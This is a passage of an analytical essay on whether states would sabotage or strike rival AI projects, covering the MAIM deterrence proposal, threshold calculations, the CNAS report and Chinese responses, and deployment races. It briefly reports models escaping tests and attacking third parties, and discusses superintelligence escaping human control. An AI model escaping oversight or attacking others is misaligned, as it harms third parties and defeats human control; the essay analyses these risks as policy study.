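The same belief should also raise State A's estimate of C. If advanced AI will decide which state dominates, State B will value its own project highly and may go to war over an attack on it. With L at 1,000, the threshold rises from 13 to 67 per cent if C is 200, and State A should never attack if C is above 300. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar point about racing. The United States might race for superintelligence because it assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, but if both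 assumptions are true, the paper argues, the race itself makes a war between great powers more likely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal in this field is MAIM, the plan for deterrence by sabotage that Arnold criticised. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the plan, which accepts the belief in a decisive advantage and tries to base deterrence on it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI.

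Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could dominate even rivals with nuclear weapons. They think its rivals would rather risk war than accept this, and could sabotage the project fairly easily, while the leading state would rather slow down than fight. If all the governments understand this, they argue, none will race to build superintelligence, and the balance of power will survive. According to Delaney, they intend this as both a forecast and advice.

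The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck. But under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival finishes an AI project, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it unfair to judge MAIM by nuclear standards. It does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

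They call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Under the definitions used so far, both count as prevention. The comparison is also less encouraging than they suggest, since inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the attacks.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

The most damaging objection is that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND commentary).

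Suppose State B would gain 100 by finishing its project and nothing by stopping, and would waste 5 if State A sabotaged it. State B does better by continuing unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that the sabotage will succeed. If sabotage also led to a war in which State B lost 100, it should stop once the chance of sabotage passed 50 per cent. But State A would also suffer in that war, so State B might doubt the threat.

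Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Protecting the project would use up money and effort that could have gone into research, and small acts of sabotage would show that the saboteur was serious and might do more. They also argue that a state that kept protecting its project and refused to talk would reveal its belligerent intentions. The point about resources is reasonable, but the last inference is unsafe, because a state that only feared sabotage would protect its data centres too, in another case of reciprocal fear.

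The threat of retaliation can deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the three RAND critics, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

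Hendrycks and Khoja think the most advanced projects are much more exposed than that, partly because their supply chain is fragile. The two sides disagree partly because they have different aims in mind. Interrupting one project close to success would be far easier than crippling a country's whole AI industry, but a state would need very good intelligence to identify that project in time.

They also disagree about whether MAIM has a usable red line, a step that a rival knows will bring a response. Wildeford and Delaney think AI progresses too gradually to offer a step as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has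 taken down its power grid with one.

That example helps them less than it seems to, because everybody would notice if the grid failed, whereas METR found it hard to measure Anthropic's acceleration even from inside the company. A rival abroad could not easily tell when mostly automated research became fully automated. Delaney suggests that a state could make its red line clear by starting with mild sabotage and escalating slowly. This would give the other side time to negotiate, but only if it recognised the sabotage as a message and knew who had sent it.

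Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Current law gives this argument little support. Attacking a data centre because of what a future model might do would be even further from meeting the *Caroline* test than the attacks on Iran's enrichment plants were. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and remark that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may change, but the first state to bomb a data centre would do so under today's norms, in which training a model is ordinary business.

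### Would the winner really dominate?

If the winner of an AI race could not dominate a nuclear-armed rival, L would be much smaller and most of the case for an attack would disappear. James Fearon argues this in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

Fearon notes that before 1945 a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy its cities. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so even a weak nuclear state is very dangerous to invade. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States or South Korea, but neither can safely overthrow its government. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state with a richer economy and better drones might still lose such a conflict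 if it cared less about the outcome.

To avoid nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly every weapon fired in return. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right together, and nobody could rehearse them. AGI might improve the plan, but without test data the state could not know how likely the plan was to work. The rival could also add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb, and many of these measures require no AGI.

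Fearon also warns against assuming that an AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If State A assumes this, L has no limit and the threshold falls to almost zero. State A would then have to attack every advanced AI project in the world, and Fearon adds that it could not trust its own government with such a system either.

FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from an American think-tank, takes the opposite view. It notes that military planners have long considered attacks on a rival's nuclear forces, despite the danger of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja also put less weight on any single weapon than on how quickly a state with superintelligence could invent and field new ones. Fearon answers that a brilliant design still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. The two sides differ mainly on how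 far intelligence can replace testing and production, and nobody has evidence from anything close to superintelligence.

Fearon is more convincing about a planned first strike than about a crisis. He accepts that AGI might make such a strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that the greater danger would then come from reciprocal fear during a crisis. His argument also does little to reassure a state without nuclear weapons. Such a state might reasonably put L very high, but it would usually be too weak to attack the leader's project.

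Others doubt that the winner would dominate, but for different reasons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the leader's advantage may stay small because rivals keep up or steal its models. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in "Against Racing to AGI" (2025), question whether winning the race would let the winner dominate completely. They consider racing dangerous in any case and prefer cooperation, though they leave some room for carefully designed deterrence.

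State A's leaders may act on what they believe L to be. Karl Mueller, who led RAND's study *Striking First* and contributed to the collection, thinks beliefs about AGI will matter more for stability than its real effects. If Mueller is right, a government could start a war because it thought Fearon was wrong about nuclear weapons, even if Fearon was correct.

### How much time would sabotage buy?

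So far q has been the chance that an attack prevents the loss for good, but sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to end it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. Progress in algorithms also makes recovery easier, because the rebuilt project would need fewer chips.

A delay therefore helps State A only if something removes the danger during it, for example if State A catches up or the two governments agree on limits. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance of this in each extra month, sabotage works 60 per cent of the time, L is 1,000 and C is 40.

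| Delay if sabotage works | Chance that the danger goes away during it | q | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9% | 0.05 | 76% |
| 6 months | 17% | 0.10 | 40% |
| 12 months | 31% | 0.18 | 22% |
| 24 months | 52% | 0.31 | 13% |

Only the two-year delay comes close to the original q of 0.3. A six-month delay triples the threshold, even though State A still believes in a decisive advantage.

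Sabotage might also make an agreement less likely. If it cut the monthly chance of an agreement from 3 per cent to 1, a year's delay would justify an attack only above 59 per cent. State B might also move its work to hidden sites, as Iraq did after Osirak, and State A would then know less about the second project than it had about the first.

A calculation like the one for a day's delay in the face of State B's columns applies here. Suppose State A puts p at 20 per cent, which is above the 13 per cent threshold, so it should attack if it has to decide today. But in a month a source inside the company can report whether the new model is as capable as rumoured. The report will be positive in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real and in 20 per cent of cases where it is not. A positive report would raise p to 50 per cent, and a negative one would lower it to 6 per cent.

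Attacking today reduces State A's expected loss by 20. Waiting and attacking only after a positive report reduces it by about 35, provided an attack is still possible then. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of losing the opportunity within the month is above about 43 per cent. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that superintelligence would take months or years to emerge, State A has a strong reason not to attack yet.

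### How likely is an attack?

Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would act against American AI and delay it by at least six months. If that also happened, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work roughly as its proponents expect.

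His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That is two cases of escalation or continued racing for every three in which the threat works. These figures are one researcher's judgments. The 17 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of war, because his 60 per cent for Chinese action covers everything from cyberattacks to open force.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are much less worried. They set out variables that affect the pressure for a preventive war, apply them to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

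Although the state without AGI has more to fear, a state that already had AGI would probably be stronger, which might lower its C and raise its q. With C at 15 and q at 0.6, it should attack at any probability above 25 per cent, even if L is only 100. It would also know from experience what AGI could do, while a state that was behind would have to guess.

The AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI", according to Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. This creates a problem for people who advise governments, because officials who expect AI to transform the balance of power are better prepared for it but may also be readier to attack. Keeping officials ignorant would be a poor solution, since they might panic when they found out. Advisers can at least tell them how uncertain a decisive advantage is, and how little time an attack might gain.

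### The CNAS report and the Chinese reaction

In August 2026, whether to attack a rival's AI project became a public dispute. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, discussed the possibility in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank. He assumes, without predicting it, that AGI is near or already exists, and asks what the United States and China would then do.

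Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, which might prove unworkable. But he considers what the United States could do if China was about to build it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missile and bomb strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to cause escalation. His recommendations include talks with China and an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene.

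*Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and vowed that China would not let "this fantasy succeed". It stressed that CNAS had close ties to official Washington and that its ideas might become policy. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), called the idea extremely reckless and said Stokes was justifying attacks on civilian infrastructure by pointing to a technology that did not yet exist.

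Neither article is a statement by the Chinese government, and both make the proposal sound firmer than it was. The proposal discussed an option and asked for an exercise, but did not recommend an attack. Still, Chinese officials cannot be sure that an American think-tank's options will never be carried out. If the debate leads them to conceal or protect their data centres, American analysts may take this as a sign that China has something to hide.

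The American side of the argument also has a weakness. Stokes's premise that AGI does not automatically bring dominance is a reason to put L well below 1,000. If L is 200, C is 40 and q is 0.3, the United States would have to be at least 67 per cent sure of the danger before striking. For open strikes on a nuclear-armed country, C would surely be far above 40, and the threshold would pass 100 per cent. An exercise could usefully show officials how quickly the threshold rises.

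### Making an attack less attractive

Now suppose State A has the lead and State B is considering an attack. Mueller describes three approaches State A could take, each of which changes a different part of State B's calculation.

| Approach | Effect on State B's calculation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI projects | An attack is less likely to work (lower q) | State A pays in advance, and State B can choose the weakest point |
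| Threaten retaliation | An attack would cost more (higher C) | State B may doubt the threat, or expect to hide its role |
| Reassure and reward | State B has less to fear from State A's success (lower p or L) | State A's promises may not bind it once it is dominant |

Protection can include guards, better computer security, spare capacity and quick repair. It need not threaten anybody, but it slows the work and costs money, and private companies may resist it. Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's means of attack as protection, but these would bring back the danger of escalation.

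Retaliation has one advantage for the United States and China, which already pay for powerful armed forces. It would probably deter a large, open attack, but it is less convincing against a small or secret one. A nuclear threat seems out of proportion to a small attack. Threatening to damage State B's AI industry in return might not help either, because if State B is losing the race, it might gladly accept damage to both sides. State B may also expect to escape blame for a secret attack, so Mueller considers better methods of identifying attackers useful under every approach.

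Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive. Mueller's examples include sharing some technology, being more open about research and even leaving data centres vulnerable. That last example conflicts with Mueller's first approach, because State A can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure State B. Hendrycks and Khoja's advice on protection also conflicts with the first approach, because they want states to avoid any protection that a rival would see as a drastic escalation.

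### Riding out the race

RAND has developed the protective approach into a broader strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against whatever military uses of AI its rivals develop. Their priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down.

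The idea comes partly from the survivable nuclear forces of the Cold War. Resilience would lower State B's chance of stopping American AI by force. Defences against AI-enabled weapons would reduce the American loss, L, if State B got ahead. If they cut L from 1,000 to 400, the American threshold for attacking would rise from 13 to 33 per cent, so the United States could wait for better evidence. State A got the same effect by dispersing its aircraft.

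Rideout's preparations would reduce L very little if superintelligence could defeat any defence within weeks. But the strategy does not depend on knowing when AGI will arrive or who will build it, and if the alarm proves false, the United States will still have stronger power supplies and better computer security. MAIM does worse in that case because a mistaken attack can't be undone.

### Can the leader show restraint?

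A state might also try to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy or overthrow them. Delaney considers several ways to do this and doubts that most of them would work. An American promise could lose its force as soon as the United States became too powerful for anyone to punish it for breaking its word.

He raises the possibility of building the promise into the AI systems themselves. Their rules could forbid them to help overthrow a foreign government, or to help anyone build a new system that lacks the same rule. This would constrain the United States in a way that a treaty could not, but the United States might refuse to accept it. China would also need to inspect the systems to confirm that the rule was there and worked, which brings back the problem of access.

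States can make few gestures with AI as clear as the Soviet withdrawal of tanks announced in 1988, because the same model can plan deliveries or military operations. To make military AI easier to recognise, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" whose members use distinct hardware or safety procedures for military systems. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. If this worked, a state could show restraint in its military systems without opening all its commercial research to inspection. But a hidden military project could still use civilian equipment, so the scheme would reassure a rival only about the systems that the rival could see.

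An easier step is to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do in war, as Mueller advises a leading state to do. He recognises that the American government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous changes. Officials who repeat those promises to win support for an AI budget may frighten Beijing more than they intend.

### The US-China channel

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. CNAS notes that their leaders discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks. In September, after another summit, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November. The two governments had not agreed on a name for the dialogue, which Beijing called the China-US AI dialogue in its own statement,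 Axios and Reuters reported.

An incident channel could be useful even before the governments agree on anything else. TechRadar points out that models developed by American companies have escaped tests and attacked third parties. If such a model attacked a Chinese company, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the American government. A quick explanation with technical records would give them another possible cause to check. But as with any hotline, the explanation could be false, or nobody might answer.

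The governments might be able to explain an attack by an escaped model through talks about incidents, but they would need inspections to show that neither country was secretly close to AGI.

### Racing to deploy first

A frightened state may also rush to deploy its own system instead of attacking its rival's. It may do so even if an untested superintelligence could escape human control and destroy both countries, though that risk would seem to give both an excellent reason to wait.

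Suppose each state can deploy now or wait until its system is safe. The first deployment has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which both states lose 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, the state that deployed first loses nothing, and the other is dominated and loses 800. If both deploy, each has an even chance of being first. If both wait, neither loses anything.

| | State B deploys now | State B waits |
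|---|---|---|
| **State A deploys now** | 580 | 300 |
| **State A waits** | 860 | 0 |

The figures are State A's expected losses. If State B waits, State A should wait too. But if State A thinks State B is more than 52 per cent likely to deploy, it should deploy first. Waiting would not remove the 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, since State B would take that risk anyway, and it would expose State A to the danger of being dominated.

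In the deployment race, a state can hold back and still suffer a catastrophe that its rival causes. This differs from nuclear deterrence, where the catastrophe is retaliation, which a state can usually avoid by not attacking.

The result depends on how dangerous each government thinks deployment is. If State A puts the risk of catastrophe at 60 per cent instead of 30, it should wait unless it is at least 79 per cent sure that State B will deploy. If it puts the risk at 5 per cent, it should rush even if it sees only a 12 per cent chance that State B will deploy. A cautious State A therefore has to worry about whether State B's leaders take the risk as seriously as it does. Joint research on how AI might escape control could help both sides, even if they shared nothing about their most capable models.

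More information about the rival's progress will not always help. In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can gain speed by neglecting safety, and found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is just behind may neglect safety to catch up, while one that doesn't know its position has less reason to. Openness may therefore fail to calm the race, and governments probably need some assurance about how their rivals will behave as well as information about their capabilities.

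### A developer that pauses its own work

A company worried about its own model faces a much easier choice than State A. In early August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity under its own rules. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began a limited release with restrictions on the model's most dangerous abilities.

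"Cannot rule out" is a low standard of evidence. It was enough here because a pause caused little loss and OpenAI could reverse it. Suppose such a pause causes a loss of 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 100. The pause is worthwhile if the danger is more than 2 per cent likely. With the same possible loss, State A could not justify an attack however likely the danger was.

The company could also use the pause to test the model directly, while a foreign government would have had to rely on leaks and published scores. Nobody was likely to mistake the pause for preparation to attack. The main drawback was that competitors could continue their work, and this drawback grows with the length of the pause. A company that expects to lose its lead may therefore resume too soon, or decide that the evidence is less alarming than it first thought.

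If a government treated "cannot rule out" as sufficient reason to attack a rival's AI project, it could justify attacking almost any advanced project, much as it could under Cheney's 1 per cent rule. It could more sensibly use such evidence to ask questions through the new channel, improve its defences and urge its own companies to test their models. A pause by one company would not stop a rival's project, and foreign governments had no independent way to check that OpenAI was keeping to its pause.
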